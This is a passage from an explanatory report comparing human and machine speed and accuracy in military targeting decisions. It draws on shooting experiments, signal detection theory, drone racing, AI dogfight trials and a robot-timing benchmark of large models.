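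At the 20 seconds per target that another user reported, one person would need 200 hours to get through 36,000 targets. At a minute each, it would take 600 hours. The software had greatly increased the number of targets to check without making a careful check any faster.

Hill and Gerras predict that people will change settings without authorisation, for example by marking decisions as less urgent, allowing more time to answer, asking for less detail, or letting the machine handle more cases alone. Each change resembles one of Miller's strategies, except that it alters the system for everyone connected to it. Hill and Gerras doubt that calling for help would work in a large battle, because everyone else would be overloaded too. This is plausible, but they support it only with reasoning and a few testimonies, without measurements of crews under such a load.

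### Are fast decisions bad decisions?

In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (2020), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote that people who do not think for "at least a minute" overlook contradictory information, suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, and see what they expect to see. He cites a hundred years of psychological research but names no study for the one-minute figure.

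The errors are real, but the sixty-second threshold is doubtful. In a common psychological model, people gather evidence until it reaches a set level, then decide. If they require more evidence, they decide more slowly and make fewer mistakes, but the model has no abrupt change at sixty seconds. Waiting also helps only if there is more to learn. An operator who looks at the same ambiguous blip for another 40 seconds may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

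The psychologist Gary Klein came to a more favourable view of fast decisions by studying experts at work, beginning with fire commanders in the 1980s. Contrary to his expectation, they mostly didn't compare options. Recognising the type of fire gave an experienced commander an idea of what to do, which signs to watch and what should happen next. The commander then imagined the plan unfolding and acted on it if it seemed to work. He changed the plan or thought of another only if he saw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

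George Kaempf, Klein and colleagues applied the idea to air defence in a 1996 study, interviewing US Navy officers about incidents they had handled. The officers put most of their effort into working out what was happening. Once they thought they knew, they usually chose the response that went with that situation and rarely compared options. This fits Klein's theory, but the interviews show how officers remember deciding and are weaker evidence that the decisions were good.

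A recognition-primed decision differs from a pure reflex because the expert expects certain things to happen next and can notice when they don't. If an aircraft judged to be attacking climbs when it should dive, an alert officer may notice and reconsider. Overload removes this safeguard, because an operator who has already moved on to the next contact won't see the climb.

In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist famous for his work on errors of quick judgement, tried to settle when intuition deserves trust. They agreed that the situation must contain reliable cues and that the person must have had plenty of chances to learn them, with prompt feedback. A fire commander with twenty years' experience of house fires meets both conditions. Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved the missile alarm, had never seen a nuclear attack, so he had to reason his way to an answer.

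Air defence lies somewhere between the two. A crew can practise against hundreds of simulated missiles and learn to recognise them almost at once. Its ability to recognise an airliner that is off course and not answering the radio depends on whether its exercises included any. Klein's findings apply best to attacks that look like the ones in training, and Sharkey's warning to such rare or deceptive cases, provided there is time to find out more.

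The captains in the Red Sea had only 9 to 15 seconds to decide. If Sharkey were right that people need a minute to decide well, no person could do so in that time, which would help the case for automating that defence. He does not object to automating it, and exempts weapons such as Phalanx and Iron Dome because people switch them on in an emergency and they "do not target humans". But his essay also lists helicopters, which usually carry people, among the things Phalanx guards against.

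## How often do people shoot wrongly when they must decide at once?

Soldiers given one second to decide in a simulator drill shot roughly a quarter of the unarmed people they saw. In *Examining cognition in action*, Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025) tested 356 American soldiers at two bases, using a simulator with a realistic rifle. Life-size images of 25 armed and 5 unarmed people appeared for one second each. The soldiers fired at 29% of the unarmed people at one base and 22% at the other, although the soldiers were in no danger.

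The error rate in combat could be much higher or lower, depending on how hard it is to tell friend from foe and how much evidence the shooter wants before firing.

### Sensitivity and the firing threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of early work on radar, treats these as separate quantities. Suppose every contact on the ship's radar gives the crew some amount of evidence that it is hostile. Missiles usually give more than airliners do, but the amounts vary. An airliner flying low with a broken IFF set may look more hostile than a missile that keeps fading from the screen.

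Sensitivity is how well the crew can tell the two kinds of object apart, wherever it sets its firing threshold. The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of hostile contacts that the crew shoots at, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts that it shoots at. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 2% becomes −2.05. A crew that guesses has a d′ of 0, and a d′ of 3 is close to perfect.

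A cautious crew might shoot at 95% of hostile contacts and 2% of harmless ones, for a d′ of 1.64 + 2.05, or about 3.7. A jumpy crew might shoot at 99% of hostile contacts and 10% of harmless ones, for a d′ of about 3.6. The two crews are almost equally good at telling hostile contacts from harmless ones, but the jumpy crew has a lower threshold for shooting. This cuts its misses from 5% to 1% of hostile contacts and makes it five times as likely to shoot at a harmless one.

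Ordering people to shoot more readily, or more cautiously, changes only their threshold for shooting. Reducing mistaken shots and missed threats at the same time requires higher sensitivity, which might come from a better radar, better training or more time.

### When few contacts are hostile

Off a busy coast, where most contacts are harmless, a crew with a 2% false-alarm rate would shoot wrongly in far more than 2% of its engagements. Suppose that 5 of every 100 contacts are hostile. On average, the cautious crew shoots at 4.75 of the 5 hostile contacts and 1.9 of the 95 harmless ones, so 29% of its engagements are mistakes. The jumpy crew shoots at 4.95 hostile contacts and 9.5 harmless ones, so 66% of its engagements are mistakes.

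The share falls sharply if half of the contacts are hostile, as they might be during a raid in empty ocean:

| Crew | Mistaken engagements if 5 in 100 contacts are hostile | Mistaken engagements if 50 in 100 are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (95% hits, 2% false alarms) | 29% | 2% |
| Jumpy (99% hits, 10% false alarms) | 66% | 9% |

Across 1,000 contacts, 50 of them hostile, the jumpy crew stops two more missiles than the cautious crew but shoots at 76 more harmless objects. That may be a good trade-off if the harmless objects are birds and stray drones and the ship has interceptors to spare, but it would be a terrible one if they were airliners.

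Signal detection theory also has a rule for where to put the threshold. The crew should fire when the evidence is at least K times as likely to come from a hostile object as from a harmless one, where:

K = (harmless contacts ÷ hostile contacts) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If 5 in 100 contacts are hostile and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, K is 19. If a miss is ten times as bad, K drops to 1.9, so a crew that fears for its ship may have good reason to fire on weaker evidence. But the crew has to guess how many contacts are hostile. If it expects a raid and believes half of them are, it will use a K of 1 instead of 19, even when the two errors are equally bad.

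### How long to keep looking

So far we have assumed that the crew has a fixed amount of evidence. In practice, evidence comes in over time, and the crew has to choose when to stop looking. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a procedure for deciding when to stop, called the sequential probability ratio test.

Suppose a crew starts with even odds that a contact is hostile. After each observation, it multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that observation would be from a hostile object than from a harmless one. It fires when the odds reach an upper limit and dismisses the contact when they reach a lower one. To be wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it needs limits of about 19 to 1 for and against, and to be wrong 1% of the time, it needs 99 to 1.

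If each observation adds only a little, the average amount of evidence required is proportional to:

(1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e) ÷ e)

Here e is the error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives 2.65 for 5% errors and 4.50 for 1%, so the more accurate decision takes about 1.7 times as much evidence. If a crew needed 10 seconds on average to reach 5% errors, it would need 17 seconds to reach 1%, but only about 3 seconds if it accepted being wrong 20% of the time. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off.

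A very similar model, the drift-diffusion model, describes the errors and reaction times of people making simple choices in a laboratory. Someone in a hurry moves the two limits closer together, so chance has more influence on which limit the evidence reaches first. Someone who expects an attack starts nearer the upper limit and so needs less evidence to fire.

Machines face this trade-off too. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test. A computer does the arithmetic faster than a person and may extract more information from each radar return, which would raise its sensitivity. But, as in boost-phase defence, it can't use data that haven't arrived yet. The proof assumes independent observations and only two possibilities, so it doesn't describe a real radar picture exactly.

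### Three experiments on tired and frightened shooters

Fatigue and fear could make it harder to tell friend from foe or lower the firing threshold. Three experiments on people who had to shoot or hold fire produced different results.

Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, tested 20 American infantry soldiers on a live-fire range. Silhouettes popped up for 0.6 seconds at 25, 50 or 100 metres. Soldiers were supposed to shoot if two white lines on the silhouette formed a T and hold fire if one line slanted. Four in five silhouettes were targets.

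Each soldier did the drill once after watching a 49-minute film about trains and once after a tedious 49-minute computer task, which involved pressing a key for every digit except 3. The soldiers wrongly shot at 32% of non-targets after the film and 48% after the task. Missed targets stayed at 6% to 7%, and the soldiers aimed as well and fired as quickly after the task as after the film. Those averages correspond to a drop from about 2.0 to 1.5 in d′, a measure of how well the soldiers distinguished targets from non-targets.

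The 48% includes shots fired between targets, so it is not exactly the share of no-shoot silhouettes that soldiers fired at. The computer task also exercised the same skill as the drill, holding back a habitual response, and Head and colleagues think this probably made the effect larger. Still, soldiers do similar tiring work on sentry duty and long patrols. Head and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a three-hour simulated sentry task, in which people who had taken caffeine confused friend and foe less often than those who had taken a placebo.

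Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019) studied fear in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*. Their participants, 22 civilians and 54 Dutch police recruits, lay in a brain scanner and faced one of two opponents, who drew either a gun or a phone. If the opponent was armed, participants had roughly half a second to shoot by pressing a button. The researchers kept adjusting this time limit so that the opponent would win about half the time. With one of the opponents, a slow or wrong response brought an electric shock.

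Under threat of shock, both groups shot armed opponents faster and more reliably. But the recruits also shot more of the people holding phones, which is consistent with a lower threshold for shooting. The civilians showed no clear increase in these wrongful shots, though an increase could easily be missed in a sample of 22.

Hashemi and colleagues also found that people froze while waiting for the draw. Their hearts slowed, more so under threat, and the recruits swayed less when they did the task standing up. People with more activity in a part of the midbrain linked to freezing were faster when they shot correctly. Freezing in this task therefore seems to have helped people prepare to act.

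In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) found that threat had much less effect. They had 79 soldiers stand in a virtual town while figures in camouflage walked towards them. The soldiers had learned one friendly and one enemy pattern, and the researchers blended the two to make some figures ambiguous. On one day, a belt gave the soldier an electric shock for each mistake, and on another day it only vibrated.

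With the shocks, soldiers decided when the figure was about 5% farther away, and they rated their confidence at 3.3 out of 5 instead of 3.8. Their discrimination did not measurably worsen. Their d′, which measures discrimination, was 1.4 with shocks and 1.1 without, an improvement that may be due to chance.

Ambiguous camouflage affected mistaken shootings far more than the shocks did. Soldiers fired at 11% to 12% of friendly figures in clear camouflage, and at 27% to 29% when the pattern was a 65:35 blend. They also became more inclined to shoot when they were uncertain.

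### Why the results differ

The third result most likely occurred because the soldiers weren't very stressed. Their anxiety scores stayed in the range for little or no anxiety, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol were the same with shocks as with vibrations. Cantelon and colleagues also suggest that the predictability of the shocks may have mattered. In earlier studies, people who could predict a shock for their mistakes shot more readily, while people under threat of unpredictable shocks got better at holding fire. The mixture of clear and ambiguous figures may have produced both effects, which could have cancelled out.

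The time available probably also matters. A soldier in the virtual town could let an ambiguous figure come closer, but Hashemi and colleagues' participants had to press the button almost at once. Head and colleagues tested tiredness instead of fear, and their drill encouraged a habit of firing because participants were supposed to shoot most of the targets.

All these tasks leave out much of what a ship's crew does. Participants worked alone, with nobody to radio and no second sensor to check, and no lives were at risk. In Head's and Zanesco's drills, at least 80% of the targets were hostile, whereas most contacts off a busy coast are harmless. People who expect enemies sensibly require less evidence before firing, so those drills may exaggerate how readily the same soldiers would fire in a place full of civilians.

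Real danger could raise or lower the error rate. Hashemi and colleagues cite reports that police officers' shooting accuracy falls from over 90% in training to 50% in real confrontations, though that is largely a matter of aim. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Heusler and Sutter, 2022) cites research on Norwegian officers who tended to hold fire in real confrontations until the attack had begun. Those officers seem to have waited longer than was safe for them.

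### Failing to recognise a friend and failing to stop

Someone may shoot a friend because they mistook him for an enemy, or they may recognise him correctly but fire anyway because their finger is already moving.

Head and colleagues believe that failures to stop explain much of what happened on their range. In earlier studies of similar tasks, people often knew they were looking at a no-shoot signal but responded anyway, because repetition had made the movement automatic. The soldiers' results fit this explanation. After the tiring task, those who fired faster tended to make more wrongful shots, with a correlation of about −0.6 between response time and errors. After the film, the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance. The value of d′ can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because it is calculated only from the shots, regardless of what the shooter knew.

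The two failures need different remedies. A sharper display or a more reliable IFF set helps a crew recognise a friend, but it doesn't help a soldier who has recognised one and can't stop himself from firing in time. He needs a movement he can interrupt more easily. Heusler and Sutter cite a simulator experiment in which police officers who held the muzzle lower were less likely to shoot an unarmed suspect and were only slightly slower.

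A machine would avoid the errors people make when they pull the trigger before they can stop themselves, which could be a real advantage at rifle range. The benefit would be smaller on a ship, where the crew usually has to identify a track and get an order before launching a missile. Misidentification is probably the greater danger there, and a machine can also mistake an airliner for a military aircraft.

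### What training changes

Training can improve these decisions quickly, at least in the short run. Heusler and Sutter had 60 German police cadets fire live rounds at life-size videos of a suspect, who drew either a pistol or something harmless, such as a passport. The cadets then trained for 90 minutes. One group practised watching the suspect's hands and hips while keeping the muzzle low, and the other had standard training in speed and precision.

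Before the training, both groups made the right decision 67% to 68% of the time. Afterwards, the group that had learned where to look was right 96% of the time and the other group 88%. The cadets less often failed to shoot when they should have, and less often shot when they shouldn't have, so they must have become better at telling the two situations apart. If they had only become more or less willing to shoot, one of these errors would have become more common.

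Training cadets where to look worked better than standard training only against armed suspects. Among the cadets taught where to look, 9 of 35 went from shooting the unarmed suspect to holding fire, compared with 10 of 25 in the standard group. That difference could be chance. There was no untrained group for comparison, so familiarity with the test may explain part of the improvement. The second test came straight after the training, too soon to show whether the benefit lasts.

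In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024) tested a revised version of the training on 52 other cadets, who used a replica pistol. They published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Cadets who learned where to look cut the time to their first shot at an armed suspect from 1.12 to 0.82 seconds, while the standard group didn't get significantly faster.

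However, none of the 52 cadets shot an unarmed suspect before or after the training, so the experiment can't show whether the training prevents wrongful shots. In Heusler and Sutter's similar test, at least 19 of 60 cadets shot an unarmed suspect before they were trained. Because the two results differ so much, neither is a safe estimate of how often police cadets in general would make this mistake.

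The simulator study suggests that choosing the right people would help less than training them. Zanesco and colleagues gave their soldiers a computer test much like the tedious digit task. The correlation between the test and holding fire correctly was only 0.18, so the test accounted for about 3% of the differences between soldiers in holding fire. They also mention early research in which people who practised holding back responses on a computer later made fewer wrongful shots in a simulator. Such practice might help with failures to stop.

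### Do critics of autonomous weapons expect too much of people?

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, defends autonomous weapons by pointing to human error. He argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, keeps fear and anger out of the decision and reliably does what he has decided to do. Heller writes that decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat.

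Heller also rejects the objection that machines lack compassion, because he thinks stress and anger do more harm in war than compassion does good. He does not accept that a machine "decides" to kill, since people have chosen which kinds of target it will attack. He concludes that it is "only a matter of time" until autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers.

The experiments support his description of people. Soldiers who fire at a silhouette they know they should spare don't reliably do what they have decided to do. Anyone who objects to a machine because it sometimes shoots the wrong target has to say how often a person in its place would do the same.

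But human error doesn't show that machines are better. If tired soldiers fire wrongly 48% of the time, a machine in the same position might do so 5% of the time or 60%, and we would have to test the machine to find out. None of these experiments did. Heller's claim that machines will do better is a forecast based on rapid progress in sensors and AI. It may come true, and may do so much sooner for missiles than for people in a street.

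A machine must also be compared with the best crew a navy could realistically provide. Some of the errors in these experiments came from tiredness and lack of practice, which rest and training can reduce without giving the decision to a machine. Rest isn't always possible, though, and a crew in its third week of attacks may be as tired as the soldiers on the range.

Heller would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", so that people's main role would be to approve the weapon beforehand rather than control it at the moment of firing. The base-rate example suggests how much testing this might take. Suppose that 5 in 100 contacts are hostile, the weapon shoots at 95% of those, and a navy will tolerate no more than 5% of engagements being mistakes. The weapon can then fire at no more than about one in 380 harmless contacts. To show this with 95%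 confidence, testers would have to present it with more than 1,100 harmless contacts, similar to those it will meet at sea, without it firing at any of them. A human crew would need to pass the same test to show that it was safe enough.

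## How fast can machines sense, decide and act?

The computer on a racing drone can respond to its sensors in about 40 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), while expert human pilots take about 220. A weapon that has to find, identify and hit an object takes much longer than 40 milliseconds, and a faster computer often saves little of that time.

### One response, step by step

Latency is the delay between an event and a machine's response to it, or the part of that delay that one component adds. To see where it comes from, imagine a vehicle-mounted gun that uses a camera to find and shoot small drones.

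The camera takes 30 pictures a second, so when a drone comes into view, the next picture is on average 17 milliseconds away. A radar has a similar delay because it must keep its beam on an object for a short time, called the dwell, to collect enough of an echo. Software then searches the picture. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) reports that this step took 24 to 30 milliseconds on an autonomous racing drone, whose software had to find the gates in each picture.

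One picture isn't enough, since the shape might be a bird or a glint of sunlight. Suppose the program waits for two more pictures, then takes 10 milliseconds to classify the object and decide whether to fire. The gun then has to turn 60 degrees at 120 degrees per second.

| Step | Milliseconds | Would a faster computer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first picture | 17 | No |
| Waiting for two more pictures | 67 | No |
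| Finding the drone in the last picture | 27 | Yes |
| Classifying it and choosing a response | 10 | Yes |
| Turning the gun | 500 | No |
| Total | 621 | |

The camera rate and detection time come from Bosello and colleagues' drone, and the other figures are assumptions. The program searches each picture while it waits for the next, so only the last search adds to the total. Computation takes 37 of the 621 milliseconds, or 6%, and a computer ten times as fast would save about 33 milliseconds.

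If the gun already points the right way, the total falls to 121 milliseconds, and waiting for pictures takes up more than two-thirds of it. A camera that took 120 pictures a second would cut that wait from 84 milliseconds to 21. But the computer would then have only 8 milliseconds to process each picture, so it would have to be faster too.

Movement can account for most of a machine's response time. In *RoboClock*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) programmed a simulated robot arm to press an emergency stop button when a motor failed. The program read the fault directly from the simulator instead of using a camera, so sensing took no time, but the arm still took about 2 seconds to press the button.

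### Why a fast computer still has to wait

Designers make a weapon wait for several looks because a single look produces too many false alarms. If a radar reports an object that isn't there in one look out of 1,000, and the errors are independent, it will make three false reports in a row only once in a billion times. But if its antenna turns once every two seconds, the third look comes four seconds after the first, and a missile flying at 1,000 m/s travels 4 km in that time. A faster computer wouldn't shorten this wait, because it depends on how fast the antenna turns.

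A radar that steers its beam electronically can look again almost at once, so a better sensor can shorten the wait between looks, which a better processor can't do. But three looks within a few milliseconds will probably all detect the same wave or bird, so they add less evidence than three looks spread over several seconds.

Some evidence takes time to appear. Suppose a crew wants to know whether an aircraft is climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, or descending to attack. If the radar's height readings can be wrong by 50 m either way, two readings can differ by 100 m even when the aircraft is flying level. An aircraft climbing at 10 m/s needs 10 seconds to gain 100 m. Averaging many readings would shorten the wait, but a computer can't measure a climb that has barely begun.

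### Drone racing

In drone racing, pilots steer drones through a series of gates at over 100 km/h, wearing headsets that show the view from a camera on the drone. The sport offers the best direct comparison of people and machines at this speed because both can fly nearly identical aircraft.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built a drone called Swift that flew itself using only its onboard sensors and computer (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. Swift's latency was 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 milliseconds for people. The human figure comes from Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza, who recorded 21 experienced pilots in a simulator and measured the delay between their eye movements and their steering (*Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, 2021).

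Swift's faster reactions gave it an average head start of 120 milliseconds over the human pilots. Its best race time beat the best human time by half a second, so the head start could account for about a quarter of that lead. Swift gained more time by flying tighter turns. Low latency may have helped there too, but Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift also planned further ahead than people, who plan only about one gate into the future.

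Swift also had the advantage of measuring its own acceleration, which a pilot standing beside the track can't feel. But its camera took only 30 pictures a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes an earlier contest, in 2022, in which another program beat the same three champions, but cameras around the arena tracked its drone's position almost exactly.

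Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. The software had no information about the other drone and couldn't recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often kept flying after one.

In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in knockout races in Abu Dhabi, according to *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, published by the university's drone laboratory, MAVLab. People and software flew the same drone, designed by the organisers, and the software relied on a single forward-facing camera, much as a human pilot does. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the Delft drone sent 500 commands a second to its motors and completed two laps in 16.56 seconds, reaching about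 102 km/h.

Reaction speed alone can't explain that win. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the software of another team that reached the podium at the same championship. That team's drone flew no faster than 43.2 km/h in the time trial. Both programs could presumably react faster than a person, so the difference probably came from how well each estimated its drone's position and how close to the drone's limits it flew. The Delft drone finished only third when four drones raced at once because, according to *MonoRace* (2026), its software had no way to avoid collisions.

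In January 2026, a human pilot, the South Korean champion MinChan Kim, beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final, Dajani (2026) reported in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. The score was 4–4 before the last race, in which the autonomous drone hit a gate and couldn't recover. Aisha AlShehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told Khaleej Times that Kim had also crashed but could carry on. She said unfamiliar lighting can cause camera errors, and turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb the sensors until the drone loses control.

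The same institute had already raced Kim in a hangar against the drone whose detection time appears in the table. Bosello and colleagues found that Kim's laps averaged 5.80 seconds and the drone's 6.02, although the drone was far more consistent. The drone crashed four times, three in collisions with Kim, who recovered from two.

Their drone also shows how a machine can partly make up for latency. Its commands took time to reach the motors, so the software predicted where the drone would be when they took effect and chose commands to suit that position. Prediction works well for the drone's own motion and helps a gun aim ahead of a missile, but it works much less well for the movements of a pilot who might turn away at any moment.

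### Air combat

In air combat, the opponent also tries to be unpredictable. In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, where a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The program received the exact position and speed of both aircraft at every moment, while the pilot had to keep his opponent in sight through a virtual-reality headset. The program also made head-on gun attacks that pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. Quick and precise aiming must have helped it, but we can't judge from the score how much, because the two sides had such unequal information.

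DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 600 m, and its safety pilots never had to take over. The flights showed that software could safely fly a fast jet close to another aircraft. DARPA did not say which side won, so the flights did not show that software could win by reacting faster.

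In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let a program called Centaur, from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range missile combat. The program manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire. Reaction speed matters little at long range. Two fighters 60 km apart and closing at 600 m/s would meet in 100 seconds, so reacting 0.2 seconds faster saves 0.2% of that time. A program might still win by choosing better positions or firing at a better moment.

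In all these tests, people had already specified what the software should treat as a gate or an opponent, so it never had to determine whether the aircraft in front of it was friendly.

### Why models that know more respond more slowly

A large vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, could in principle help with that question by comparing a radar track with an airline timetable, the morning's briefing and a garbled radio call. But it is slow because it produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a calculation involving billions of stored numbers.

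The network that turned Swift's position into motor commands had two layers of 128 nodes, which works out at about 21,000 stored numbers. Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, has about 27 billion, more than a million times as many. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on eight data-centre processors, it took an average of 4.6 seconds to answer a query. Most of that time went on producing nearly 1,200 tokens, at a measured speed of 274 tokens a second.

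Zhao and colleagues' RoboClock test consists of 60 simulated tasks in which a robot has to act at the right time, such as closing a valve before a flask overfills. Earlier tests usually paused the simulated world while the model computed. Zhao and colleagues ran the tasks once with these pauses and once without them.

| Model | Success with the clock stopped | Success with the clock running |
|---|---|---|
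| π0.5, retrained on most of the tasks | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| OpenWAM-α, retrained on most of the tasks | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.7% | 1.0% |

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and an instruction directly into movements. OpenWAM-α also predicts what will happen next, which takes longer. The other three are general-purpose models without any special training for robots, and they controlled the arm through a set of ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "press". They did better than the robot models when the clock stood still and lost most of that advantage when it ran. Gemini lost less than GPT-6 Astra because it typically needed three queries for a successful task instead of six.

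The models failed mainly for reasons other than speed. Even with the clock stopped, the best model succeeded in only 19% of attempts, while people steering the same robot by remote control succeeded in 96%. Slowness is the easier problem to fix. When Zhao and colleagues simulated faster hardware for GPT-6 Astra, going from 35 to 3,000 tokens a second raised its success rate from 5.7% to 18.0%. Delays that rule out a large model today may shrink considerably within a few years.

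Published latency figures for the robot models are easy to misread because they can be much shorter than the robot's reaction time. π0.5 needed only 4.2 milliseconds of computation per movement, about a fiftieth of a human pilot's reaction time, but it plans movements in batches of 50, which cover 2 seconds. If the robot carries out a whole batch before it looks again, it can take more than 2 seconds to respond to something that happens just after a look.

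Retraining also made π0.5 worse at waiting. When Zhao and colleagues delayed the event that the robot was supposed to respond to in some laboratory tasks, its success rate fell from 50% to 10.5%. It acted too early in 66% of those attempts, apparently because it had learned when the event usually came instead of waiting for it. A gun with the same fault would fire when attacks had come in training, even if no attack had begun.

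### Pairing a slow planner with a fast controller

Robot designers often combine the two kinds of program, and Zhao and colleagues recommend this for future systems. A large model sets a goal every few seconds, such as which valve to close and when. A small controller then adjusts the robot's arm dozens or hundreds of times a second to reach that goal, without waiting for the large model's next output.

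RoboClock includes a simple version of this. The large model can prepare a movement and tie it to one spot in the camera picture, and the arm moves as soon as that spot changes. The response is quick because the movement is already planned. But any change at that spot triggers the movement, whether the cause is the expected event or someone's hand.

A weapon with the same design has the same weakness. The fast layer has the least context for telling friend from foe because it only has time for a few simple measurements, such as speed, height and direction. The slow layer might receive a radio call that a friendly helicopter is coming in low from the north. If the slow layer takes 4.6 seconds per answer and the call arrives just after it has started one, the fast layer may not receive the instruction to hold fire for 9 seconds. In the worked example, the fast missile left the ship only 4 to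 6 seconds once system delays were subtracted, so the ship might already have had to fire by then.

Designers can move some context into the fast layer. Before every shot, a small program can check for an IFF reply and whether the track lies inside an airline route. An officer could also have a switch that immediately stops all fire towards the north without going through the slow layer. These measures protect only the friendly forces and airliners that someone planned for in advance.

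### Radio delay and jamming

On a ship, the sensors, computer and crew are in one place. A drone's operator may be hundreds or thousands of kilometres away, which adds a delay that training cannot remove. If the link runs through a satellite that stays above one point on the equator, at an altitude of about 36,000 km, a picture takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the operator, and the command takes as long to return. During that round trip of about half a second, a drone flying at 30 m/s moves about 14 m and a missile flying at 1,000 m/s moves nearly half a kilometre.

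A radio signal takes only a ten-thousandth of a second to cross a direct 30 km link. Jamming is a bigger threat than delay at that range because it can cut the link altogether. A weapon that needs approval must then either hold fire, which lets the enemy disable it with a jammer, or act on instructions stored on board.

This is a strong argument for deciding on board, even when there is plenty of time. But jamming also cuts off information that might save friendly forces, such as a warning from another unit or an order to cease fire. The software that can run on board is also limited. The Delft drone weighed less than a kilogram and carried its own computer, but it could hardly have carried the eight data-centre processors that Zhao and colleagues used. A small weapon that loses its link therefore loses both its operator and any large model it relied on remotely.

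### Which parts of a combat response can machines do reliably?

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, divided the work into four kinds of behaviour in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), extending an older scheme by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. Skill is practised movement with constant feedback, such as keeping an aircraft level. Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure, such as a checklist for an engine fire. Knowledge-based reasoning is needed when no rule fits, and expertise is the ability to judge such a situation quickly.

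Her example of knowledge-based reasoning is the airline captain who lost both engines over New York in 2009 and had to decide whether he could reach an airport. He landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

Cummings argued that skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate, provided the sensors are good enough, and that rule-based ones are often suitable too. She thought people do better than machines as uncertainty grows. In her view, a drone might reliably hit a fixed target on a military base, but it couldn't tell from live images that it had found a particular person and that its weapon wouldn't kill anyone else.

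Her judgement about skill has held up well. In 2019, the best autonomous racing drones still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot, but by 2023 Swift was beating champions. Later races also support her condition about sensors, since unfamiliar light or another drone's turbulence can still make the software fail.

| Kind of behaviour | Part of the ship's response | What machines can do now |
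|---|---|---|
| Skill | Following a track, aiming, steering an interceptor | Often better than people when the sensors work and conditions resemble those in training |
| Rules | Ranking missiles by time left, checking for an IFF reply | Fast and consistent, but only as good as the rule and the data |
| Knowledge | Explaining a track that fits no rule | Large models can attempt it, but take seconds and often fail at physical tasks |
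| Expertise | Judging at once whether an ambiguous track is hostile | Neither the races nor RoboClock tested it |

Her account of knowledge needs more revision. She wrote that AI programs "cannot generalize" beyond the variables their designers chose. That is no longer true of large models. Without any training for robots, Gemini 4 Argon completed 24.5% of the RoboClock tasks when it had no deadline. But her claim still fairly describes many faster programs. On the 15 tasks that Zhao and colleagues left out of the retraining, no retrained model succeeded more than 2% of the time, even without a deadline.

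Handling laboratory glassware is very different from identifying aircraft, so these percentages don't predict how often a large model would mistake an airliner for an attacker.

The high, slow track on the ship's radar could fall under any of the last three rows of the table. If it answers the IFF signal, a rule is enough to classify it. If it doesn't answer but is following an airline route 20 minutes behind schedule, classifying it requires connecting those facts. A large model with access to the timetable might do so within the minute available against a slow missile, but against the fast missile it would have time for one answer at most.

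## Which weapons already react without waiting for a person?

Some weapons already fire without a person approving each shot. A gun that serves as a ship's last line of defense, for example, only has to check whether something fast is on course to hit the ship, which its radar can measure. These weapons don't have to interpret an aircraft's behavior, such as why an airliner is behind schedule.

### Phalanx tests course and speed

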